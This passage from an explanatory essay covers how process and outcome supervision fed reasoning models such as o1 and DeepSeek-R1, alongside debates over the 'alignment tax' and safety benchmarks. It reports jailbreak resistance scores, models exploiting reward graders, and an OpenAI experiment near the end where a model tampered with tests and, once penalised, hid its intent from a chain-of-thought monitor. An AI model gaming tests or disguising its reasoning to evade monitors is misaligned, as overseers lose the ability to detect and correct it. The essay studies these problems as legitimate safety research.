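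Months later, informed outsiders were still guessing how OpenAI had trained o1. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert proposed that OpenAI rewarded outcomes and had other language models check intermediate reasoning. He considered such checks close in spirit to process rewards, though they might happen only after a wrong answer and need not cover every step.

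### Where the safety scores came from

o1-preview resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous main model. On StrongREJECT, which tests a model against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1-preview scored 0.84. The rise was smaller on jailbreaks written by people, from 0.86 to 0.96, according to the system card.

OpenAI credited these results to teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. It also wrote that it could not train policy compliance onto o1's hidden reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewarding good reasoning steps had made the model safe.

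The system card contains a more direct test of the idea, because OpenAI also evaluated versions of the models that could already reason at length but lacked their final safety training. If the reasoning training had improved alignment by itself, these versions should have refused harmful requests at least as reliably as GPT-4o. The early o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o in nine of twelve categories and better in none. Asked for illegal sexual content, it responded safely 57% of the time, compared with 97% for both GPT-4o and the finished o1-preview. However, the early o1-mini matched or beat GPT-4o in all twelve categories, and OpenAI did not explain why the two early models differed.

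The same versions allow a rough estimate of the alignment tax from OpenAI's safety training. The table shows scores on three tests of ability before and after that training, with the tax in brackets. OpenAI tested a near-final version of o1-preview and sometimes the released version.

| Test | o1-mini | o1-preview, near-final | o1-preview, as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in real software | 31.6% → 35.8% (−4.2) | 38.4% → 28.4% (+10.0) | 38.4% → 41.4% (−3.0) |
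| Troubleshooting biology protocols | 63.9% → 67.6% (−3.7) | 74.5% → 73.1% (+1.4) | 74.5% → 81% (−6.5) |
| Multiple-choice questions from OpenAI's job interviews | 73.7% → 77.3% (−3.6) | 80.4% → 76.8% (+3.6) | Not given |

The tax is negative for o1-mini, positive for the near-final o1-preview and negative for the released o1-preview, so its sign can change with the version a company chooses to compare. OpenAI changed more than the safety training between versions, and a gap of 3.6 points on the interview questions is three or four answers. The figures rule out a severe tax on these tests, but they cannot show whether the safety training itself made the models more capable.

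In December, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explained how the company had made the o-series models safe, and described the method as "a combination of process- and outcome-based supervision". At first sight this vindicates AE Studio. The procedure has four stages:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no data about safety.
2. It shows a model the relevant safety rules together with a prompt, and collects chains of thought that refer to those rules. A reward model that knows the rules filters out bad examples.
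3. It removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model to imitate what remains, so that the model learns to recall the rules and reason about them unaided.
4. It uses reinforcement learning, with the reward model again judging compliance.

Only the imitation in the third stage counts as process supervision, and only in the broad sense that Uesato and colleagues used in 2022, which included imitating complete solutions. Nobody labels individual steps, and OpenAI said the procedure needed no human-written reasoning or answers. In the last stage, the judge model scores the response against the rules, according to *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety. The December account therefore does not support the claim that rewards for each step had improved o1's safety.

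OpenAI had a capable reasoning model before it added any safety data, and presented the result as an example of how better capabilities can improve safety. A negative alignment tax requires the safety method to make the model more capable. A model that reasons well may be easier to teach safety rules, but a developer who cared only about performance could stop before adding the safety data.

### A tax compared with what?

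Several commenters on AE Studio's essay made versions of this point before the December publication. One, in the most detailed comment, argued that a technique's tax depends on what someone uses it for. Suppose a developer makes an AI agent think through the consequences of an action before taking it. The agent can check whether the action will work, what it will cost, whether it is ethical, or all three. Thinking ahead improves performance, but the ethical check adds a little time, so its tax is small but positive.

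The commenter applied the same reasoning to RLHF. AE Studio had compared GPT-4 with its base model, the raw text predictor from which OpenAI built it. But a developer who does not care about safety would still use RLHF rather than release the base model, and would tell the raters to reward helpful answers without penalising harmful ones. The commenter expected the resulting model to be more capable than one also trained to be harmless.

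AE Studio replied that some techniques, like the agent's forethought, can serve either alignment or capabilities, while others improve both "by their very nature". It put RLHF in the second group because even companies with little interest in alignment had adopted it. This explains why companies use RLHF, but it does not answer the commenter's point about harmless and helpful-only versions. The first stage of OpenAI's December procedure produces the alternative the commenter had in mind, a model trained only for helpfulness.

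Step labels are open to the same objection. PRM800K's labellers graded mathematics, and mathematical performance was what improved. If OpenAI had also asked them to mark down steps that were correct but hard for a person to follow, the labels might have done more for oversight. Comparing two PRMs, one trained with that extra instruction and one without, would have shown any loss in performance, but nobody measured this in 2023.

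Another commenter said that the alignment tax should reflect cost, so an alignment technique still carries a positive tax if the laboratory knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability. AE Studio replied that an alignment technique might sometimes be the cheapest way to gain a capability. That is possible, but showing it would require an example that compares costs.

Someone else pointed out that people use "alignment tax" for at least three quantities:

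- how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one
- how much harder it is to build the transformative AI we are likely to get if it has to be safe than if it does not
- how much an average piece of alignment work takes away from AI's general usefulness

AE Studio's examples concern the third quantity, which can be negative while the first two stay positive. To use invented figures, if dangerous AI is 10 years of work away and safe AI is 15, a technique that removes two years from each has a negative tax in the third sense, because alignment work has made AI more capable. But safe AI still takes five years longer than dangerous AI, which now arrives in eight years. The commenter thought it "way too hasty" to call such a situation optimistic.

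The team agreed that the three were different, and said it was interested only in techniques that would draw developers away from the dangerous route. In the example, such a technique would remove more years from the safe route than from the dangerous one. If it removed four years from the first and two from the second, the gap would shrink from five years to three. This would still not satisfy Soares, because dangerous AI would come two years sooner, leaving less time for research that nobody can speed up.

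A related, longer-term objection was that an agent pursuing one goal will do worse at it if it must also serve another, because the added requirement can only remove options, and may remove the best plan for the first goal. Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, replied that this was a reason to build concern for others into the agent's own goals, and suggested that other social skills might depend on that concern. This would remove the conflict for the agent, but a developer who wants only performance would still face the tax when choosing the agent's goals.

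One commenter suggested large machine-written datasets as another candidate for a negative tax. The data would show good values or powerful AI systems that obey people. Companies were already producing artificial data to improve capabilities, so they might be willing to include this kind. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which used automatically generated reasoning about safety rules, later had something in common with this proposal.

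### When useful and aligned mean the same thing

AE Studio wrote that GPT-4 was both far more useful and far more aligned than its base model, which was "the opposite of what the 'alignment tax' model would have predicted". A commenter replied that these were two measures of nearly the same thing. A raw text predictor often ignores instructions, which makes it useless and, by this standard, unaligned. Any training that gets it to follow instructions will improve both measures.

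The commenter then gave a hypothetical example of a real tax. The base model would usually be reluctant to work, but with the right prompt it would sometimes write excellent code, occasionally with a subtle, deliberate security hole. The RLHF version would reliably write beginner-level code with no security holes. A developer would then have to give up skill to get trustworthiness.

The same overlap affects the evidence for step labels, because a good step in mathematics is a correct one. A test that separates usefulness from alignment would need reasoning that is correct but deceptive, or honest but mistaken. Neither the May paper nor o1's mathematics scores provide such a test.

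The sharpest exchange was about whether RLHF helps at all. One commenter claimed that it makes alignment worse by covering up failures. AE Studio called this empirically false for existing models, because without RLHF they would readily explain how to make anthrax or bombs. The commenter replied that AE Studio was treating alignment as a property of a model that shows in its behaviour. RLHF removes behaviour that people can recognise as bad, the commenter argued, so the model will look aligned almost by definition, whether or not the wider problem has improved.

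The commenter proposed judging a technique instead by what it lets AI do to society. RLHF can train an AI moderator to remove spam accounts, but it can also train the spam accounts to sound human and sell more, and the second task is probably easier. On this view, a technique that makes AI more profitable brings more AI into a world that has not learned to handle it. AE Studio repeated that everyone else was already moving at full speed, so techniques that reduced the danger along the way were worth having.

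Both sides were partly right. A model that refuses to help with anthrax prevents real harm, and the commenter gives it almost no credit for that. But a jailbreak score counts only failures that a grader can recognise, so it cannot show whether less obvious failures have become rarer or better hidden. The same worry would apply to step labels if a developer trained a model against them, which Lightman and colleagues had not done.

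AE Studio later made a similar case to policymakers and investors in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. It drew a comparison with the designers of the F-16 fighter, whose insistence on a light aircraft had at first seemed naive to military leaders.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

Two months before the essay, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a way to settle some of these arguments with data. The team, led from the Center for AI Safety, distrusted verbal reasoning about which research helps safety, and asked whether models that do well on a safety test are simply the more capable ones.

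The method begins with 12 ordinary tests of ability, including MATH and GSM8K, the two collections that OpenAI and DeepMind had used to study process supervision. The researchers rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which models differed most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one test, and each w is that test's weight. Across 26 chat models, this single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, and −100% means reversed ones. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

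| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognising right and wrong | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Questions used in research on overseeing advanced AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Long passages used in the same research | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
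| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety tests correlated so closely with capability that a company could raise its score by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. The first row supports the commenter who thought AE Studio had measured the same thing twice.

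Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do. Ren and colleagues complained that researchers increasingly used the term for process-based feedback and better mathematics scores instead of distinct safety problems. One of their examples was *Math-Shepherd*, a 2023 method for producing step labels without human graders.

By Ren and colleagues' criterion, OpenAI's main result in 2023 was a capability result, because the PRM outperformed the ORM on MATH, which is part of their capability score. Grading a PRM on how well it finds the first mistake in a solution would be closer to what an overseer needs, but a model that is good at algebra is probably also good at spotting errors in algebra. Ren and colleagues did not test this, and they advise against assuming the answer without measuring it.

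Their work on calibration suggests a better measure. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and it correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across language models. When the researchers measured calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

DeepMind's reasoning error measure does something similar for process supervision. It covers only problems the model got right, so a model cannot improve its score merely by answering more of them correctly. DeepMind's process-based training had lowered reasoning error while barely changing the number of right answers, which is the kind of gain Ren and colleagues were looking for. A comparison of two training methods on one model cannot show whether reasoning error also falls by itself as models get stronger.

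A high correlation suggests that a property will improve anyway as models grow, which is a reason to spend research effort elsewhere. But the property may still matter, because an overseer needs to know whether a step is correct even if every new model gets better at checking. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that a low correlation does not show that a test measures anything important.

Judged this way, o1's jailbreak score is better evidence of progress on safety than OpenAI's mathematics result. Among the 26 chat models, the more capable ones tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak, but o1-preview was both more capable than GPT-4o and much harder to jailbreak. Ren and colleagues had written that if a widely used technique made robustness rise with capability, researchers could move on to other problems. This is close to what AE Studio hoped for, though OpenAI credited the improvement to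 teaching the model its safety rules. The problem was also not solved. When outside testers used automated methods to rework requests that the models had refused, o1-preview resisted 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%.

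## Did the published results feed reasoning models? The evidence to 2026

OpenAI has never disclosed how it trained o1, so the model's scores cannot show whether the May 2023 work helped to produce it. That work could have contributed to later reasoning models in three ways. OpenAI's researchers learned from doing it. Other laboratories could read the finding that models trained on step labels pick out right answers better than models trained on answer labels. Anyone could also download the step labels, PRM800K, and train on them. Critics of the publication can point only to the finding and the labels, because OpenAI's researchers would have learned the same things if the company had published nothing.

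### What OpenAI's researchers credit

The staff who worked on process supervision and on reasoning models overlapped a good deal. Hunter Lightman, the first author of the May paper, later worked on o1. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* (2025) describes his team, MathGen, as instrumental to OpenAI's reasoning models. Wei, another OpenAI researcher, told Scientific American that he was on MathGen when he and his colleagues made "a mad dash" to build a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

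Lightman and two colleagues described o1's origins in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman had spent most of his roughly two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics. The team had built "various different bespoke systems" for this. It then trained a model with the method that led to o1, and that model outscored them all on mathematics tests. When Lightman read its chains of thought, he saw it stop, write that something was wrong and go back to look for another approach. He had not expected this from a model that predicts one token at a time.

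Brown gave a similar account. The researchers had discussed at length how to get a model to notice its mistakes and try something else. When they let the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline", it began to do this almost on its own.

The 2023 best-of-N system sounds like one of Lightman's bespoke systems, though he didn't name it. If it was, then o1's method beat the PRM system at the task it was built for. The researchers credit reinforcement learning, longer thinking and OpenAI's willingness to keep paying for research that often failed. Lightman doesn't mention step labels when he explains how o1 came about.

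His silence is weak evidence, though. The hosts acknowledged that their guests were limited in what they could say, and Brown compared hiding o1's chain of thought to keeping a model's weights secret. The interview would have sounded much the same if a PRM had graded some of the reasoning during training, or picked out good examples to start from. Two years of work on mathematical reasoning also very likely taught the team something useful for o1. That know-how is therefore the most plausible link between the 2023 work and reasoning models, and it bears on whether OpenAI should have done the research, not on whether it should have published it.

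### Step labels without the graders

PRM800K had a rival within seven months. In December 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, showed how to make step labels by computer. Peiyi Wang did the work during an internship at DeepSeek, the Chinese company that later released a competitor to o1. The method needs only problems with known answers:

1. A model writes a solution, one step at a time.
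2. For each step, a second model takes the solution up to that point and finishes it eight times.
3. If at least one of the eight attempts reaches the right answer, the step counts as good.
4. A PRM learns to predict these labels.

Such labels still depend on checking the final answer. In Maxwell's howler about (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4, a model that continued from the false step would still get the right roots, so the step would be labelled good, although a person reading it would reject it. When Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps of school arithmetic by hand, the best version of their method agreed with them 86% of the time.

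The automatic labels were good enough to raise scores. A PRM trained on them did better than one trained on PRM800K at choosing among a LLaMA model's solutions to MATH problems (LLaMA is Meta's family of open models). Wang and colleagues suggested that this was because they had about four times as much data and because OpenAI's labellers had graded only GPT-4's solutions, which are written differently from LLaMA's.

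They also ran the experiment that Lightman and colleagues had left for later, using a PRM's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, given one attempt at each problem.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Rewards from an ORM | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Rewards from a PRM | 84.1% | 33.0% |

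Measured by performance alone, the alignment tax was −2.3 points on GSM8K and −1.7 on MATH. This excludes the considerable computing power used to produce the labels. The labels also came from answer keys, so OpenAI's safety argument, that people endorse each step, does not apply. After training, the PRM was no longer better than a simple majority vote at choosing among the model's solutions. With 256 solutions per problem, the PRM was right on 41.1% of the test problems and the majority vote on 42.3%.

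Google DeepMind had less success with OpenAI's data. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied how much a model can gain by spending more computing power on each question. They first trained a PRM on PRM800K to guide a search through possible next steps, but found the data "largely ineffective for us". Even best-of-N selection turned up bad solutions from Google's PaLM 2 that the PRM scored highly. They too blamed the difference between GPT-4's writing and their own model's. Collecting human labels for PaLM 2 would have been expensive, so they made labels with the *Math-Shepherd* method instead.

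With those labels, and a strategy that adapted to the difficulty of each question, Snell and colleagues matched best-of-N selection with about a quarter of the computing power. On questions the smaller model sometimes got right, extra thinking could help it beat a model 14 times larger, but on the hardest questions it hardly helped. This is the clearest case of the published finding feeding research on reasoning, because Snell and colleagues took the idea of scoring steps from the earlier papers, even though they discarded the data. But their paper came out in August 2024, only a month before o1, so it cannot have been the source of OpenAI's approach.

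PRM800K remained useful, mostly to people who study PRMs. *R-PRM* (2025) started from its human-labelled cases and had a large language model write an analysis of each one. In November 2026, *SPRM* (2026) still used a model trained on the dataset as a baseline, though by then that model was easy to beat. On MATH problems, it found the first mistake in 47.8% of faulty solutions, while o1-mini, which is not a specialised grader, found it in 83.5%. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a PRM trained without labels is competitive with supervised ones at choosing answers.

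The part of the release that spread furthest may be its test set, which nobody argued about. Wang, Snell and their colleagues adopted the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had kept for testing, and these became a standard test for reasoning models under the name MATH-500. A common test helps every laboratory see whether it is making progress, but any other sample of 500 MATH problems would have worked as well.

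### Copying o1 from the outside

Groups trying to reproduce o1 when it appeared had to guess at its method, and published work on process supervision shaped their guesses. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) records one attempt that began on the day of the release. The team read the eight sample chains of thought OpenAI had published, counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and concluded that the model was exploring a tree of possible steps and backing out of bad branches. To build such a tree, they needed a way to identify bad steps.

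They used PRM800K to make their first artificial chains of thought, because it already contained solutions with graded steps. They also took 6,998 correct solutions from it to teach a small model the format, and tested candidate graders on part of it. For the final grader they chose o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, which had come out a month earlier. Of the candidates, o1-mini agreed best with the human labels, and using it was the easiest way to get good step labels.

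Qin and colleagues then turned each tree into a long chain of thought that included wrong turns, reasons for rejecting them and corrections. Training on 327 of these chains raised a model's score on the 500 test problems to 42.8% or 47.0%, depending on its earlier training data. Training on 327 direct solutions from the same trees gave scores about eight points lower, at 34.8% and 38.6%.

That result is hard to reconcile with the rules for PRM800K, under which labellers stopped at the first mistake. In o1-style reasoning, the model often follows a mistake with "wait" and a correction. A grader that penalised every false step would discourage the model from trying doubtful ideas, while one that forgave false steps would need to know whether the model would later correct them. The 2023 finding concerned short solutions that a person could read line by line, which reasoning models no longer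 wrote.

Still, many people guessed that o1 depended on step rewards. *o1-Coder* (2024), an attempt to reproduce the model for programming, followed *Math-Shepherd* in training a PRM on labels from a tree search. None of these efforts came near o1. Qin and colleagues' best model reached 47.2% after a final round of training, compared with 78.2% for OpenAI's 2023 PRM system, which used a far larger model.

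### DeepSeek does without step rewards

In January 2025, DeepSeek gave the first detailed public account of how to train a model of o1's quality, and the method used no step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. For the simpler one, R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a large text predictor, without first showing it worked examples. A program checked the final answer to a mathematics problem, or ran code against test cases. The only other reward, weighted equally, was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.

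For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and the algorithm compared each one's reward with the rest of the group:

credit for a solution = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every line of a solution receives the same credit, so a false step in a solution that still reached the right answer would also receive +1.73.

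This is outcome supervision in its simplest form, and it worked well. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives though no one had rewarded those habits, much as Brown said of o1. The finished R1, which also learned from examples and from rewards for helpfulness and safety, scored 97.3% on the 500 MATH problems with one attempt at each.

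DeepSeek had tried PRMs, and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons:

- In general reasoning it is hard to say what a step is.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Models may label steps badly, and human labelling does not scale.
- A model in training learns to exploit a PRM, which then needs retraining at further expense.

DeepSeek found that process reward models (PRMs) were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the computing power they required. It added that its own failure with PRMs did not prove the approach could never work.

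DeepSeek also rejected outcome reward models for reasoning tasks, because a model can learn to exploit any learned grader, whether it scores steps or answers. A program that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit. The R1 result therefore shows that exact checking works well where an answer key exists, but it is weak evidence about tasks without one. For general questions, DeepSeek used learned reward models, ran into the same exploitation, and limited that training to the last 400 training steps.

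Long solutions probably made PRMs less reliable. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that a PRM's risk of error grows with the length of the chain of thought. As a hypothetical example, a PRM that judges each step correctly 98% of the time would judge a ten-step solution without error about 82% of the time, but a 200-step solution less than 2% of the time. R1-Zero's solutions could run to tens of thousands of tokens.

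Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published its Kimi k1.5 model in the same month and reported strong reasoning without PRMs or tree search. The two laboratories reached similar conclusions without needing PRM800K.

The 2023 finding may still have influenced DeepSeek. R1's learning algorithm, GRPO, came from an earlier DeepSeek project on mathematics that had also experimented with rewards for steps. Zhihong Shao, who co-wrote *Math-Shepherd*, led that project. Process supervision was part of the group's work on reinforcement learning for mathematics, and may have helped draw the group into it. The finding could also have slowed DeepSeek, since working on PRMs for R1 took time away from the method that worked.

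### Where step-level grading came back

Once training on final answers had become standard, researchers returned to the information it wastes. If a solution goes wrong in its seventh line, the six correct lines lose credit too, and if every attempt at a hard problem fails, the model learns nothing from them. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, about a third of the solution came before the first mistake.

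Their method uses a PRM only to locate that mistake, which is the same information OpenAI's labellers had supplied. Right solutions get a reward of 1. In wrong ones, the lines before the mistake get 0.5 and the rest get 0. Suppose a model writes one right solution and one wrong solution with a mistake halfway through. The credit after subtracting the group average, leaving out some rescaling and a refinement described below, is as follows.

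| Part of the solution | Answers only | First mistake located |
|---|---|---|
| Right solution, every line | +0.5 | +0.375 |
| Wrong solution, before the mistake | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| Wrong solution, from the mistake on | −0.5 | −0.625 |

The good lines now lose much less than the bad ones. Liu and colleagues compared this method with GRPO, which uses only answers, and with an older method that adds the PRM's average step score to the reward for the answer. The figures are averages over eight sets of mathematics problems.

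| Model | Before training | Answers only | Step scores mixed in | First mistake located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

Training models to maximise step scores did worse than ignoring the scores, as DeepSeek's experience would suggest. Using the scores only to locate a mistake gained 1.4 to 1.9 points over training on answers alone, and took about 10% more running time. So there does seem to be a small negative alignment tax on performance in reinforcement learning, at least for small models that number their steps. Most of the improvement still came from training on answers, which accounted for 19.8 of the 21.2 points gained by the 8B model.

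The model still learned to exploit the reward when it covered all the lines before the first mistake, by splitting its reasoning into many tiny steps so that more text came before the mistake. The researchers reduced this by withholding the reward from the last stretch before the error. Their PRM came from Zhang and colleagues, who had made its labels by combining the *Math-Shepherd* method with a language model's judgement, so the gain did not depend directly on human labels.

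Proofs are a stronger case for grading the reasoning, because most of them have no final number to check. Lightman had this use in mind when someone asked him about proofs in 2023. DeepSeek had given up on PRMs for problems with final answers, but it returned to judging reasoning for proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Experts graded a first set of proofs, DeepSeek trained a verifier to find faults and score whole proofs as the experts had, and a second model then learned to write proofs that the verifier would accept. With a lot of computing power at test time, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

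The verifier judges a complete proof, so it is not a PRM in the 2023 sense. It is closer to the middle method in OpenAI's small-scale experiment, which gave each solution a single label and rejected any solution with a bad step. It also fits Ought's 2022 prediction that supervising process would matter most where outcome data runs out. But Ought had hoped for help with policy and forecasting, where experts would find it much harder to agree on what counts as a fault.

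The idea of scoring steps has lasted much better than the dataset, and few of the systems that brought step-level grading back used people to label the steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists human graders, sampled completions and automated judges as three sources of labels that researchers have used. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes how the uses of PRMs have also broadened, from ranking finished answers to guiding searches and training models.

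### How the forecasts of 2023 turned out

In August 2023, Habryka expected end-to-end reinforcement learning to make a big difference to what models could do, while Christiano expected a marginal difference. The evidence below, as of 2026, covers their four disagreements.

| Subject | What happened | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end reinforcement learning | It took R1-Zero from 15.6% to 77.9% on a hard mathematics exam. | Habryka, by a wide margin |
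| Written chain of thought | Models gained more from it and wrote much more of it. | Christiano, on its usefulness |
| Splitting a task among separate calls | The big gains in reasoning came from one long chain of thought, which does not test the forecast directly. | Undecided |
| Readability after such training | R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, but still consisted of recognisable steps. | Christiano, with a warning from Habryka's side |

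Habryka was right on the most important point, since end-to-end training became the basis of a new kind of model. But Habryka had also expected thinking to move from the written text into the model's internal computation, and the same training instead made the text longer and more important. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of one set of competition problems using about 700 tokens per problem, while R1 solved far more of them and wrote roughly ten times as much.

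DeepSeek measured a small alignment tax from making reasoning readable. It added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, which slightly lowered performance, but kept the reward because people preferred reasoning they could read. Lightman and his colleagues said people can interpret o1's chains of thought. Readable text may still not be a faithful account of how a model reached its answer, and both men had expected some decline in faithfulness.

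Whether Habryka's forecast was right depends partly on how a PRM is defined. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines it so broadly that an ORM counts as a trivial case, with the whole solution as its single step. By that definition, every reasoning model has been trained with process rewards. In the ordinary sense, where someone or something judges the individual steps, R1-Zero was trained without them, so the forecast stands.

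If Habryka is right on this point, both the case against publishing and the case for it are weaker. If the fastest way to get strong reasoning was to train models on whether their final answers were correct, PRM800K gave competitors little help. But OpenAI had also hoped that developers would choose process supervision because it was safer and performed better. Training on answers, the less safe method, had improved enormously by January 2025, and the developers whose methods are public chose it as soon as it worked better.

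### What would have happened without the paper

No alignment researcher seems to have published a later judgement on whether OpenAI should have released the paper or the labels. AE Studio claimed in 2024 that o1 vindicated process supervision, and Ren and colleagues complained that such work passes for safety research, but both were discussing the technique rather than the release. The people who argued about acceleration in 2023 did not return to this case in print, so any judgement has to come from the technical record.

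That record suggests that PRM800K's labels gave groups without money for graders a head start of roughly seven months, since anyone with answer keys and enough computing power could make a substitute by December 2023. Laboratories with their own large models got less from the labels, as Snell and colleagues found. However, *Math-Shepherd* presents its method as a remedy for the cost of human labels, and the team might not have looked for one without evidence that step labels were worth having.

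It is harder to say how long others would have taken to produce that evidence. DeepMind had published its comparison six months before OpenAI. A separate group presented a "step-aware verifier", which used automatically generated step labels, at a conference in July 2023, too soon for it to have been a response to OpenAI's May paper. But DeepMind's result had been close to a tie, and follow-up papers that autumn had titles that echoed OpenAI's, such as *Let's reward step by step* and *Let's reinforce step by step*. If OpenAI had not published, research on PRMs would probably have been delayed by some months, but not by years.

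It is unclear whether those months would have delayed reasoning models. DeepSeek's records suggest that the timing depended instead on having a strong enough text predictor to start from. Its early experiments with smaller models "consistently failed", and reinforcement learning began to work only when the company moved to larger and better ones. DeepSeek later repeated the training on a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1, so that o1's output could not have been in the model's training data. The method still worked, and the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 examination, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version.

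That experiment does not show that anyone would have tried the recipe without o1. OpenAI's announcement in September 2024 showed every competitor that large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning worked, and Qin and colleagues assembled their team because of it. It must have been a far stronger signal about where to invest than a paper on choosing among finished solutions. If the May paper sped up the development of reasoning models at all, it most likely did so by attracting researchers or prompting outside work that helped OpenAI reach o1 sooner. Only OpenAI's internal records could show whether that happened.

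## Did oversight gain? From rewarding good reasoning to leaving it alone

In 2023, OpenAI argued that process supervision would also help oversight, because rewarding steps that people approved of would teach models to reason in ways people could follow and check. By September 2024, when it released o1, OpenAI had decided not to train the model's hidden reasoning to win approval.

### Why OpenAI left o1's reasoning alone

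When OpenAI announced o1, it said it might one day want to monitor the model's hidden chain of thought, for example to see whether the model was manipulating a user. Monitoring works only if the model is free to write what it is thinking, so OpenAI said it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the reasoning. It also did not want to show users unfiltered thoughts, so it showed them a model-written summary.

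Suppose an AI sales assistant writes in its hidden reasoning that it will frighten a customer into buying a warranty. If its trainers penalise that sentence, the assistant may stop frightening customers, or it may only stop writing the sentence, and its reasoning would look the same in both cases.

In *OpenAI o1*, a LessWrong discussion of the release, one reader called this policy their favourite detail because it gave the model no incentive to hide deceptive thoughts. They expected a model beyond human level to work out that it should hide them anyway, but thought that under this policy people would probably get a warning first. Another reader thought OpenAI had contradicted itself, since it also said it had taught o1 to reason about its safety rules. OpenAI's account of deliberative alignment that December suggests how both statements could be true. The company trained the model to imitate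 examples of reasoning about the rules, but in the later reinforcement learning it scored the response rather than the reasoning.

Outsiders gained little from the policy. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison complained that customers paid for reasoning they could not read. Any improvement in oversight went to OpenAI, which also had a commercial reason to hide the reasoning.

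### Penalising bad thoughts

Six months later, OpenAI published *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reported an experiment that supported the policy. Its first author, Bowen Baker, had also co-written the May 2023 paper.

The researchers trained a model of the same class as o1 on programming tasks. It received a partly written program and had to make all the tests pass, which it could do honestly or by tampering with the tests. They prompted GPT-4o to look for cheating. GPT-4o caught far more when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions, because the model often wrote out its plans there, sometimes with the words "Let's hack".

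The team then lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The penalised model cheated less than an unpenalised one and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one example, an unpenalised model wrote that it would skip all the tests, then skipped them. A penalised model wrote at length about what might be wrong with a counter, then replaced a test's check with a line that did nothing.

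The monitor in this experiment read only the reasoning, because the team wanted to study the reasoning in isolation. A monitor that also saw the code could have noticed the missing check. The researchers expected inspecting code to get harder as models wrote more complex programs, and gave the example of a bug in 10,000 lines of code.

OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought. Light pressure could make models more capable and better behaved, but developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intentions. A company that wanted presentable reasoning could have a separate model rewrite it for users.

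A developer who tracked only performance and visible misbehaviour would have considered the penalty a success and recorded a negative alignment tax, because performance rose and visible misbehaviour fell. But the monitor became worse at catching the remaining cheating, and measuring that decline requires an independent way of finding the cheating.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said people had expected this result for years. In internal discussions since 2023, and probably earlier, he and others had speculated that training away bad thoughts would produce disguised ones. He was pleased that OpenAI had run the experiment, and even more pleased that it had published a strong recommendation.

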